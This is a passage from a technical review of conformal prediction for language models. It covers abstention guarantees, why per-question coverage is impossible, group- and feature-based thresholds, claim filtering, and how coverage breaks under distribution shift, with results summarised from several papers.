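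With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, either there is no threshold or the error rate among the answers given is at most α. The paper states this under exchangeability, but its proof assumes the questions are independent. The proof also requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a stricter confidence level to account for testing several of them.

For a single threshold with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the more precise of their two bounds (Clopper–Pearson) requires at least 29 answers to pass, and if exactly 29 pass, all must be right. For the 60%-accurate model with random scores, the probability that all 29 are right is 0.6²⁹, less than one in two million. The procedure would almost certainly report that the target was unattainable.

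Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday reasoning. They used semantic entropy as the score, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The table shows averages over 100 random splits of CommonsenseQA, with a 10% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound. The last column is calculated from the others.

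| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Wrong among answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 87% | 9% | 65% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18% | 84% | 9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 77% | 9% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23–24% | 62% | 9% | about 48% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27% | 61% | 9% | 55% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 13% | 7% | 39% |

Every model in the table meets the second limit at a target well below its usual error rate, and all but Vicuna-13B answer most questions. Semantic entropy clearly separated their right answers from their wrong ones. If the scores were random, the last column would match the second column.

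The seventh model, Vicuna-7B, was wrong on 41% of questions, almost the same rate as the model in the example. Its score was good enough to meet a 20% target in every split, but too weak for a 10% target in 66 of the 100 splits, where no threshold passed.

On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.8% of questions, so it met the 10% target while answering 99.9% of them. This result reflects the model's accuracy and doesn't show that its score was any good. Qwen2.5-3B was wrong on 16.3% of TriviaQA questions and could answer only 52% of them at the same target. Qwen2.5-14B had a similar error rate on CommonsenseQA, 16.8%, but answered 87%. Accuracy can't explain that difference, so the score was probably much better at separating right answers from wrong ones for Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA.

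Whether a target is attainable depends partly on the calibration procedure, although Dong and Shinnou attribute failure to the quality of the model and its score. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, OpenChat-3.5 had no passing threshold in any split under the cruder Hoeffding bound. Under the Clopper–Pearson bound, it had one in every split and answered 67% of questions. The model, score and data were the same, so a score can still be informative when the model abstains on every question.

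The theorem doesn't cover their experiments either, because they tried every calibration score as a threshold and dropped the stricter confidence level. Most error rates were still below target, but Vicuna-13B passed at the 5% target in only 14 splits of CommonsenseQA and averaged 5.5% errors in those.

The score came from the answering model's own samples, so it could reflect either self-knowledge or the general difficulty of the questions. The same is true of repeated sampling for GPT-4's claims.

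### When the user chooses the answer rate

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, criticise Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues for limiting wrong answers as a share of all questions, and argue that users need to know how often the model is right when it answers. But their own method lets the user choose only how often the model answers, not how often those answers are right. It sorts the calibration scores, where lower is better, and sets the threshold at the position matching the chosen answer rate, which requires no labels.

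The labels then give a lower bound on the share of given answers that are right. With a large calibration set, it is approximately:

(share of right answers kept × overall accuracy)/answer rate

If the 60%-accurate model answers 25% of questions and its score is random, it keeps 25% of its right answers, and the bound is 0.25 × 0.6/0.25 = 60%, the model's ordinary accuracy. A perfect score would keep about 42% of the right answers, for a bound of 100%. A random score satisfies this guarantee as easily as any other, so the evidence that a score separates right answers from wrong ones is how far the bound rises above the model's ordinary accuracy.

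The bound is also less strict than it looks, because its derivation treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time could easily get 65 of 100 calibration questions right, and the bound could then exceed 60% even with a random score.

Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-3-8B on six datasets, from trivia to school mathematics, at answer rates from 10% to 90%. They report that, on average, 75% of the answers given were right. That figure is hard to interpret without the models' accuracy without abstention, which varies greatly between datasets. AUROC is more informative because it directly measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the average AUROC over the six datasets for three scores. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's wording was under the model's own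 predictions, and P(True) is the probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is true.

| Model | Perplexity | P(True) | Xu and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Their score uses the model's internal activity. Researchers think much of a language model's factual knowledge is in its feed-forward blocks, which process each word's representation separately. For each word of an answer, Xu and colleagues measure how much these blocks contribute to the representation, how far it turns from one step to the next, and whether its direction is more typical of right or wrong answers. A separate machine-learning model (XGBoost) combines measures based on these signals with the word's probability.

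This score separates right answers from wrong ones well, so the models' activity contains information about which answers are right. Training the same kind of predictor on the rival scores mostly failed to improve them, so labels alone don't explain the improvement. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset, with labels, to work out which activity accompanies right answers and to train the predictor. Software outside the model then used the activity to decide when to abstain, so their claim that the method "enables LLMs to admit a lack of knowledge" goes further than the evidence.

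P(True) is closer to an admission, since the model itself judges the answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.70 for Gemma on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but its average AUROCs were close to 0.5, which is what a random score would get. If these models had used P(True) to decide when to answer, they would usually have done little better than the model that answers a random 25% of questions.

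## Does the guarantee apply to the question being asked?

The guarantees for answer sets, filtered claims and abstention are all averages over questions, so a procedure can meet them and still fail on nearly all questions of some kind. Suppose 90% of questions are common and 10% are rare, and a procedure's answer sets contain the right answer for 99% of the common questions but only 9% of the rare ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%, which meets a 90% target, but someone who asks a rare question gets a set without the right answer 91% of the time.

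*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in medicine. A doctor's predictions of how far a drug will lower blood pressure could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

A single threshold can produce this kind of failure. In the solubility example, an option enters the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20. Suppose the right answer reaches 0.20 on 99% of common questions but on only 9% of rare ones, where the model typically puts 0.95 on a wrong option. Most rare questions then get a set containing only one wrong answer, which looks just like the set for an easy question. If the model's probabilities reflected its lack of knowledge, they would be spread more evenly, and the right answer would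 reach 0.20 more often. Overall coverage is still 90%, even though the model has no self-knowledge on the rare questions, where users most need it.

### What the 90% means once the question is known

Even when a model's probabilities are perfect, the chance that a given set contains the right answer can be above or below 90%. Suppose the model assigns 0.55 to D, 0.25 to A, 0.15 to B and 0.05 to C, and that across questions with these probabilities, each option is correct exactly that often. The set {A, D} then has an 80% chance of containing the answer. A question with 0.93 on one option gets a one-answer set with a 93% chance, and a set that lists all four options is certain to contain the answer.

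The 90% is an average, over all the questions that might have come up, of the chance that the set contains the right answer. Anyone who has seen the question, or even just the size of the set, has information that the average doesn't reflect. With a perfect model, the user could find the chance for a particular question by adding up the probabilities of the answers in its set, but that figure would come from the model, not from the guarantee. With a real model, nobody knows in advance how far to trust the sum.

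The guarantee sets no minimum accuracy for sets that contain only one answer. These sets are the easiest to misread, because a user may assume they are right at least 90% of the time. LLaMA-13B's one-answer sets did come close to 90% accuracy in most of the subject areas Kumar and colleagues tested.

### Why no method can promise 90% for every question

Statisticians have proved that the stronger promise is unattainable in any useful form. It would require that, for every possible distribution of questions and answers, and for almost every question x:

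P(Y is in C(x), given that the question is x) ≥ 1 − α

A guarantee for "almost every" question allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that no method can usefully achieve this guarantee unless the question has a positive probability of its own. He presented the result as a version of a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, whose paper appeared in 2014. Barber and colleagues restate it for numerical answers, where any method that meets the guarantee must return ranges of infinite average length at almost every question, except those with positive probability.

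A question with four options shows why. Suppose the question is very unlikely to appear in the calibration set, and its right answer is D. If the right answer were C and nothing else changed, the calibration data would almost certainly be the same, so the procedure would treat the question the same way. Since it has to cover the right answer 90% of the time in either case, it must include C and D about 90% of the time each. The same reasoning applies to A and B, so the average set contains about 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 options, the same number as with random scores. For numerical answers, every possible number has to be in the range about 90% of the time, which is why the average length is infinite.

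A good model doesn't help, because the guarantee has to hold even if the model's probabilities are wrong. A guarantee that assumes nothing about the model can't depend on the model's self-knowledge, however much it has. The meaningless rule mentioned earlier, which lists all four options on a random 90% of questions and none on the rest, does meet the guarantee for every question.

The exception for questions with positive probability covers those that recur word for word. If 5% of a help desk's users ask how to reset a password, the operator can calibrate on that question alone. Technically, every possible prompt has some positive probability because text is made of discrete characters, so the theorem for continuous inputs doesn't apply directly. This makes little practical difference. If a prompt has a one-in-a-billion probability and there are 1,000 calibration questions, then by the argument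 above, each option must still be in the set at least 89.9999% of the time.

The results also assume no knowledge of how answers vary between questions. If similar questions have similar distributions of answers, methods that use information from similar questions can approach 90% coverage for each one as the data grow. Someone has to supply this extra assumption, which can't be checked for every question.

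Barber and colleagues also examine a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of questions, including groups nobody has thought of. A crude way to provide it is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Failures then affect only 1% of questions, so even if they all fall in one group of 10%, that group's failure rate is 10%. But 99% coverage usually requires much larger sets. They prove that when no single input has positive probability, no method can do essentially better, apart from a minor variation that sometimes returns an empty set.

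### Separate thresholds for named groups

The impossibility argument relies on a change to a question that the calibration set is unlikely to contain. The argument doesn't apply to a few large groups chosen in advance, because the calibration set contains questions from each. The simplest remedy is therefore to compute a separate threshold for each group.

With 1,000 calibration questions in the rare-question example, about 100 are rare, and these set the threshold for rare questions. Both groups then have at least 90% coverage. Common questions lose their surplus coverage and get smaller sets. For rare questions, the threshold has to rise until it admits right answers that the model gives almost no probability, so most of their sets list three or four options. These sets are large because the designer chose the groups and the labels showed that the model was weak on rare questions. The model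 still puts 0.95 on a wrong answer, so the large sets are not a sign of humility.

When a patient belongs to overlapping groups, such as people under 25 and people with diabetes, Barber and colleagues use the most cautious threshold from any of those groups that is sufficiently large. This works well if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. They measure its complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If the groups can divide up almost any 2n + 2 cases in every possible way, where n is the number of labelled cases, coverage for every group again requires sets about as large as those from the crude method.

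### Thresholds that depend on features of the prompt

Named groups are awkward when a weakness changes gradually, for example with how famous a person is. In 2023, Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in which the threshold is a function of features that the designer chooses. It guarantees that

E[f(X) × (covered − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f in a chosen class

where "covered" is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. If f is 1 for rare questions and 0 for all others, the equation says that coverage on rare questions is exactly 90%. If f is the number of times people have viewed a person's Wikipedia page, coverage is 90% when each person counts in proportion to their page views. A class with only constant functions gives ordinary marginal coverage. A class with every possible function would give coverage for each question, which the impossibility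 results rule out.

The method fits the threshold by quantile regression. At α = 0.1, a calibration score above the fitted threshold is penalised nine times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so the best fit leaves about 90% of the scores below. The method also includes the new question in the fit, trying each possible value of its unknown score, and uses some randomisation to make the coverage exact. The proof requires exchangeability and a class built from a finite number of features.

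*Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) shows that ordinary quantile regression on held-out data is already close to the best any method can do for groups in the worst case. But someone still has to choose the functions. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with models, stresses this in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), where she writes that there is no "knowledge-free" way to protect against changes in the mix of cases.

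### Letting the error level vary

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) adapts this approach to claim filtering, where higher scores are better. It addresses two problems. A guarantee for the average prompt may fail for some topics, and meeting a 90% target often means deleting most of the text.

One conformal method filters false claims out of a response and states the probability that none remain. This probability varies with the prompt, and the method uses a separate set of labelled responses to determine how far to lower it to keep at least 70% of the claims. For a GPT-3.5-Turbo response about how often people need a shingles vaccine, an ordinary filter set at 90% removed nearly everything, while this method kept almost everything but with a stated probability of only 63%. The stated probabilities are guaranteed to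 be correct on average within each chosen group of prompts and each band of probabilities. For instance, among responses with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% are free of false claims.

The score is also trained. It is a weighted combination of four signals from GPT-3.5-Turbo: agreement between repeated samples, stated confidence, the order of the claims, and the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked about a claim. Training adjusts the weights to keep as many claims as possible, recomputing the thresholds as the weights change.

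This training has to account for conditional coverage. In a simulation with numerical data, Cherian and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one designed to produce short ranges subject only to marginal coverage. The earlier method sometimes gave shorter ranges, but its coverage was extremely poor where the data were noisiest. Answer sets could have the same problem. In the rare-question example, a procedure could reach 90% overall by covering every common question and none of the rare ones. A small average set size is therefore weaker evidence of discrimination if coverage is very uneven.

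For the main experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered several thousand medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each claim by checking it against a reference answer. The researchers averaged the results over 100 random splits, with 2,354 responses for calibration and 500 for testing. At a fixed 90% target, the trained score kept 39% of claims, compared with 24% for agreement between samples alone. When the error level varied, the filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most responses, and the advertised probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. They closely matched the share of responses that were actually free of unsupported claims. (The lower end of the range is partly a design choice, because the researchers didn't allow the target to fall below 50%.)

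The second experiment used biographies of 8,516 people. The filter could leave up to three false claims in each because the scores were less informative than for the medical questions. With a single threshold, coverage was substantially lower for people with less popular Wikipedia pages, who probably appeared less often in the training data. When the threshold depended on page views, coverage was accurate at every level of popularity, because the filter kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

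Coverage can be lower for obscure people even when the scores are no worse for them. Suppose the filter catches 95% of false claims, whoever the biography is about, and a single surviving false claim counts as a failure. A biography with two false claims then fails 10% of the time, while one with six fails 26% of the time. Lower model accuracy alone can therefore reduce coverage, just as it can enlarge answer sets.

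### Learning the weak areas from the prompt

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, avoid choosing groups or features by hand. Lower scores are better in their method, which splits the labelled data in two:

1. A separate language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
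2. On one part of the data, a small neural network learns to predict a suitable threshold from those numbers.
3. The procedure divides every claim's score by the threshold predicted for its prompt.
4. It uses the other part of the data to set a single conformal threshold for these ratios.

The marginal guarantee holds no matter how bad the network's predictions are, because the rank argument applies to any scores, including the ratios. Coverage for particular kinds of prompt is not guaranteed and depends on how good those predictions are.

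The researchers generated 300 responses in each of eight categories with three open models, and GPT-4o labelled the claims. The table shows how often Gemma-3 12B's filtered responses contained no false claims in four of the categories, averaged over random splits. The target was 80%.

| Category | One threshold | Learned from the prompt | Separate threshold for each category | Cherian and colleagues' method |
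|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Average gap from 80%, all eight categories | 6.45 points | 0.85 points | 0.50 points | 2.12 points |

Unlike the learned method, the last two methods use each new prompt's category. For Mistral 7B, the average gap fell from 3.60 points with one threshold to 0.87 with the learned method. The same pattern appeared in multiple-choice questions from 16 MMLU subjects when the researchers calibrated all the subjects together, unlike Kumar and colleagues, who calibrated each subject separately. With Llama-2-7B, a single threshold gave coverage that was too high for professional medicine and too low for clinical knowledge.

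The small gaps are averages over many random splits, and a user who calibrates only once can expect larger gaps. Within a single category, the learned method's coverage typically varied by five or six points between splits, partly because each category had only about 90 test prompts.

The improvement in coverage barely changed retention. The filter and the single threshold each removed 81% of Gemma's correct claims and 82% of Mistral's. The main difference was that the filter deleted more text about artworks and less about inventions. The scores were weak at identifying false claims. The best one had an average precision of 0.24 on Gemma's claims, compared with 0.14 for random scores. So a filter can have similar coverage across topics even when its scores do little to distinguish true claims from false ones.

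### Where the information about weak areas comes from

Each of these remedies depends on information about where the model is weak, and most of that information comes from outside the model. With separate thresholds, the designer names the groups and uses the labels to find which ones have high scores. With page views, the designer guesses that fame matters, takes the figures from Wikipedia, and uses the labels to measure how much difference fame makes. In Rubashevskii and colleagues' method, a separate language model represents the prompt, and a network learns from the labels which prompts need stricter filtering. The answering model provides the claims and their scores, but not the adjustment for each prompt. This adjustment resembles the outside classifier that marked questions as easy or hard for Model A.

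In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, the threshold and error level depended on the lengths of the prompt and response, the question's source dataset, and the average and spread of the agreement scores for the response's claims. Only the agreement scores reflect how consistently GPT-3.5-Turbo answered, and the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed compared with the other features.

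The resulting 63% for the shingles answer depends on the researchers' decision to keep 70% of the claims. With a stricter filter, the same response would have come with a higher probability. The figure sounds like GPT-3.5-Turbo's estimate of its own reliability, but the model never produced it.

Cherian and colleagues also show that such a confidence figure can change from prompt to prompt and come with a proof, yet contain no information about individual prompts. In a simulation, they let the advertised probability vary from case to case but included only constant functions in the function class. The average advertised probability still matched average coverage, as the theorem guarantees, but the advertised probability of a particular case was unrelated to its real chance of success. Adding the advertised probability to the features fixed this.

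### Is a marginal guarantee worth having?

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, criticised conformal prediction in a series of blog posts. His main complaint, as Hullman summarises it in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, is that marginal coverage is often not what people need. A patient wants to know about their own diagnosis, and no distribution-free method can give a guarantee about that one case. In a later comment, Hullman quotes his charge that the guarantees are "conflating the probability the algorithm is correct with the probability the prediction is correct".

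Recht also objects that researchers care more about having a guarantee than about whether the sets are useful. For example, a researcher can claim 95% coverage with only two data points. (By the usual rule for the threshold, those sets would have to include every candidate.) He adds that acting on predictions often changes which cases come next, which undermines exchangeability. He argues that if a bad decision can be corrected later, a single best prediction followed by corrections is nearly as good as anything else.

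Hullman accepts these limitations but disagrees with the conclusion. Her example is a doctor diagnosing a skin condition with help from a neural network. A set of possible diagnoses might remind a hurried doctor of one they had overlooked, and its size gives some idea of how uncertain the prediction is. The set should be compared with what the doctor would see otherwise, such as the network's top prediction or a fixed number of top predictions with unreliable probabilities. She also points out that Recht overlooks the methods that make coverage hold within groups. One reader adds that mistakes in medicine are often hard to correct, because a wrong diagnosis usually leaves the patient with worse options than before.

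Experiments on whether conformal sets help people have had mixed results. In a follow-up post, Hullman describes a study from her lab in which people labelled images after seeing a vision model's top prediction, its top ten, or a conformal set with 95% coverage. On images like those the model had trained on, the sets offered little advantage and sometimes reduced accuracy. On distorted images, people did slightly better with the sets, even though these averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. That advantage may just reflect how often each display contained the right label, which was 95% for the sets, 83% for the top ten and 70% for the top prediction. Another research group, commenting on Hullman's first post, reports a preregistered trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee.

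Cherian's reply to Recht, *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, addresses the other average in the guarantee, which is over calibration sets. He describes the extra "+ 1" in the threshold formula as a correction for bias. With 100 calibration questions, the correction is already smaller than the typical variation in coverage between calibration sets. The correction shrinks as 1/n and the variation only as 1/√n, so the correction matters even less with more data. Cherian therefore concedes that worries about this average are reasonable, and argues that the method's real contribution is the score and the use of held-out data. He leaves Recht's question about individual cases to a later post, although his work with Gibbs and Candès partly answers it.

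Recht is right about what the guarantee promises, and neither reply disputes it. Hullman is right that an imperfect guarantee doesn't make the sets useless. Her case requires the sets to be larger when the model is more likely to be wrong, and whether they are depends on the score. If the sets help doctors, that would be some evidence of discrimination, but a fixed list of common alternatives might help too.

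### Can a user treat a conformal set as a belief?

A model should be able to revise its self-knowledge when it learns more, but a conformal set can't be revised in this way. In *Conformal Prediction == Bayes?*, Datta and colleagues give further reasons for treating a conformal set as a certificate of validity rather than a belief.

Part of their argument is that a conformal set depends on the calibration questions, whereas a belief about which compounds are soluble shouldn't. In the solubility example, the threshold was 0.80 and the set was {A, D}. If the calibration set had contained more hard history questions, the threshold might have been 0.90, and option B, with a score of 0.85, would have been included, even though nothing about chemistry or the model's view of the question would have changed.

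Datta and colleagues oppose the view that conformal prediction is a disguised form of Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of every possible answer as evidence arrives. They prove that a conformal procedure, once converted into probabilities, exactly matches a Bayesian rule only in cases that are exceptional in a precise mathematical sense. The view they oppose has some support, because both approaches start from exchangeability. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that any ordinary probability distribution over an endless exchangeable sequence is equivalent to Bayesian updating about an unknown source. Some older methods related to conformal prediction also give the same predictions as Bayesian ones in special cases.

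They also prove that someone who treats such rank-based predictions as probabilities, and keeps updating them as data arrive, is open to a Dutch book, a collection of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. The result needs an infinite collection of bets, so it is more a sign of inconsistency than a practical danger. It also doesn't affect users who treat the sets only as a final check. Datta and colleagues recommend using the sets this way and keeping a full probability model underneath for any updating.

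Readers of Hullman's follow-up post had a similar argument. One objected that controlling long-run error rates isn't enough when a single decision has unusually high stakes. Another replied that it's legitimate to want that control, and that Bayesian models also misdescribe what people know.

A language model's own probabilities are the natural candidate for the underlying belief. A chemist who rules out A can rescale the other three probabilities, which raises D from 55% to 73%, but that figure is only as accurate as the model's probabilities.

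## What happens when new questions differ from the calibration questions?

If new questions differ from the calibration questions, coverage can fall below its target without any change in the model. Suppose a procedure's answer sets contain the right answer for 100% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones. The calibration set is half easy and half hard, so coverage on that mix is 90%. If hard questions later rise to 90% of the mix, coverage falls to 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%, even though the model, scores, threshold and coverage for each kind of question are unchanged. A shift to 90% easy questions would instead raise coverage to 98%.

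The rank argument doesn't apply when new questions differ from the calibration questions. Right answers to hard questions tend to have worse scores, so when most new questions are hard, the right answer's score misses the threshold more than 10% of the time.

### How exchangeability fails in practice

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists reasons to expect such shifts once a system is in use. Users adapt to earlier responses, the documents that the system retrieves change, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the model. Users alone could cause the shift in the 82% example by sending the system fewer easy questions as they learn which ones they can answer without help.

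The turns of a conversation also depend on one another, because a mistake in the second turn can cause errors in the next eight. Suppose the answer sets are right at every turn in nine out of ten ten-turn conversations and wrong at every turn in the other one. Coverage is 90%, but a user whose first set is wrong can expect nine more wrong sets. With scores this clustered, 1,000 calibration turns from 100 conversations provide only about as much information as 100 independent questions, and the standard deviation of coverage is three percentage points instead of one. The rank argument still works if each conversation counts as one case and the conversations are exchangeable.

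A change of topic is easier to test. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated on one subject area of MMLU and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 areas. They used 16 open models, six-option questions and a 90% coverage target. Every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several missed it on more than half. A change in phrasing can also lower coverage if it alters the probabilities the model gives to right answers.

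Even the settings used to run a model can matter. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed but varied the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

In the solubility example, changing the temperature changes the prediction set but not the order in which the model ranks the four options. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of D rises from 0.55 to 0.78 and that of A falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The old threshold admits options with a probability of at least 0.20, so the set shrinks from {A, D} to {D}. At T = 2, it grows to {A, B, D}.

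Doula and Mühlhäuser tested four-bit versions of eight small models at T = 0.5, using thresholds from each of 12 combinations of settings. The table shows the models' average coverage against a target of 90%.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
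| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Pooling calibration data from all 12 combinations gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Using the largest of the 12 thresholds restored coverage in nearly every case but produced larger sets. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each reduce coverage. Their main comparisons don't cleanly separate the two effects, because the calibration settings differed in both temperature and quantization even when the researchers held one deployment setting fixed.

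### A threshold from another model's claims

Changing the model causes more trouble for claim filtering, because the claims change too. Chen and colleagues had three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M, write responses for filtering. They then compared calibrating on 50 hand-labelled GPT-4 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's study with calibrating on the tested model's own responses to 50 held-out prompts.

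With the GPT-4 data, the share of error-free responses often fell below its target, especially when the target was strict. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on mathematics. Some entailment scorers seemed largely unaffected by the change with Qwen3-4B, but the filter then deleted many more true claims. The same scorers did worse with Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration data must come from the same generator and scorer that the user will deploy.

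The change of model may explain only part of the drop. GPT-4 had answered without a reference text, whereas the open models had one, and the test claims were labelled by gpt-5-nano rather than by people. Even if the scores were equally good, a threshold set using GPT-4's responses would be too lenient for a model that makes more false claims per response, just as a single threshold was too lenient for biographies of obscure people.

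In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test response with false ones and left the calibration data unchanged. They generated the false claims with gpt-5-nano and, to make them convincing, kept only those that the model classified as claims it might have produced itself. The share of error-free responses fell sharply as the replacement rate rose, for all three scoring models and on biographies, search questions and mathematics. On mathematics, the share dropped rapidly even at the 10% rate. A very strict target could raise it again, but the filter then removed many of the true claims.

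Part of this drop would happen even if the scorers spotted false claims as well as before, because more false claims give them more chances to miss one. The inserted claims were also unusually convincing, so they were probably harder to detect. But they were deliberate fabrications, not the answering model's own mistakes, so failing to catch them is weak evidence about whether a model can recognise its own errors.

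A user who expects false claims can add some to the calibration set. Chen and colleagues tried this on test responses with a 25% rate of such claims. When they calibrated with a 10% rate, the share of error-free responses was far below the target. Calibrating with a 25% rate raised the share to the target, and a 50% rate made the filter stricter than necessary.

Exchangeability roughly holds once the rates match, so the rank argument predicts this recovery for any scorer. However, many more responses were empty, most noticeably on mathematics, because the added false claims had raised the threshold and the scores were not good enough to keep the true claims above it.

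### What each repair has to know

To use this repair, the user has to guess the rate of false claims. Other repairs need different information.

If the user knows exactly how the mix has changed, they can weight the calibration questions to match the new mix. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. In the 82% example, hard questions rise from 50% to 90% of the mix, so each hard calibration question gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each easy one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The new threshold is roughly the score with 90% of the total weight at or below it. This threshold is higher than the original, so the sets cover about 89% of hard questions, and overall coverage returns to 90%.

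Reweighting also assumes that the same question still has the same right answers. A change in tax law would break this assumption, because the old labels would be wrong. Reweighting can't make up for hard questions that are missing from the calibration set. It also doesn't correct for a change in the model or temperature, so the user has to rerun the calibration questions under the new settings. The old labels still work for multiple choice, but in claim filtering the model writes new claims, which somebody has to label.

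Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of calibration questions, which a standard formula estimates as (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). For 50 hard and 50 easy questions with these weights, the effective number is 61 instead of 100.

Nobody knows the correct weights for real prompts, so Lin and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones by their meaning. Calibration prompts that look more like the new ones get larger weights. In their tests, the weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models, most of all where ordinary calibration had fallen furthest short. The sets grew only modestly.

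The method needs a batch of prompts from the new subject, but not their answers. It guarantees coverage of 90% minus a term for how much the scores still differ between subjects after weighting. The user can't measure that term without the answers. Lin and colleagues warn against reading the larger sets as a sign that the model has become reliable. The weights come from the prompts alone, so they contain no information about the model's confidence.

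Barber, Candès and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, deal with shifts that nobody can describe exactly. The user gives each calibration question a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 without looking at the data. They prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes when calibration question i and the new question swap places. For independent questions, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two questions' distributions give to any event.

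In the 82% example, t is 0.4 because the probability of a hard question rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so dᵢ is at most 0.64. With 99 equally weighted calibration questions, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 63 percentage points, far more than the actual drop of 8.

Unequal weights can tighten the bound. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration questions come from the old mix and 20 from the new one. With equal weights, the bound is 51 points. Reducing the weight of the old questions to 0.1 lowers it to 18, although fewer questions then effectively set the threshold. Without a shift, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds. To choose useful weights, the user needs some idea of which calibration questions most resemble the new ones (often the most recent). The user also can't calculate the bound without knowing how far the distribution has moved.

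Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the scores, so a change that does not affect the scores does not reduce coverage. This may explain what a commenter reported on Hullman's post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. The commenter predicts the size of health insurance claims and found that coverage held up through Covid, although drift measures kept indicating that everything was changing.

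Online adjustment, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't require knowing how the questions have shifted. After each question, the system uses feedback on whether the set contained the right answer to adjust the error level for the next one. In a simple version with a 10% target, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001, so the changes balance only when one set in ten misses. The level stays bounded because at zero the sets contain every option, so it rises, and at one they are empty, so it falls. Over a long run, the miss rate therefore settles at 10%, whatever the shift.

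This method also works for a random number generator. It requires the right answer after every question, which few chatbot users supply. It also controls only the long-run failure rate, so the failures could all be on one kind of question.

Hullman's point that there is no "knowledge-free" protection against shift applies to all of these methods. She also criticises papers that describe the conformal score as a measure of how strange a new case is, as if it could detect a shift. The score can't detect a shift if the model is as confident on unfamiliar questions as on easy ones, as in the earlier example with rare questions.

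### Confidence and validity

Xie distinguishes a model's confidence from a procedure's validity, meaning whether a statement such as "90% coverage" is true under the conditions of use. In the 82% example, the procedure loses its validity while the model's confidence on every question stays the same. Online adjustment can restore validity without changing that confidence. Xie's article is a discussion piece with no experiments, but the temperature results illustrate the reverse case, in which the confidence figures changed and recalibrating under the new settings made the procedure valid again.

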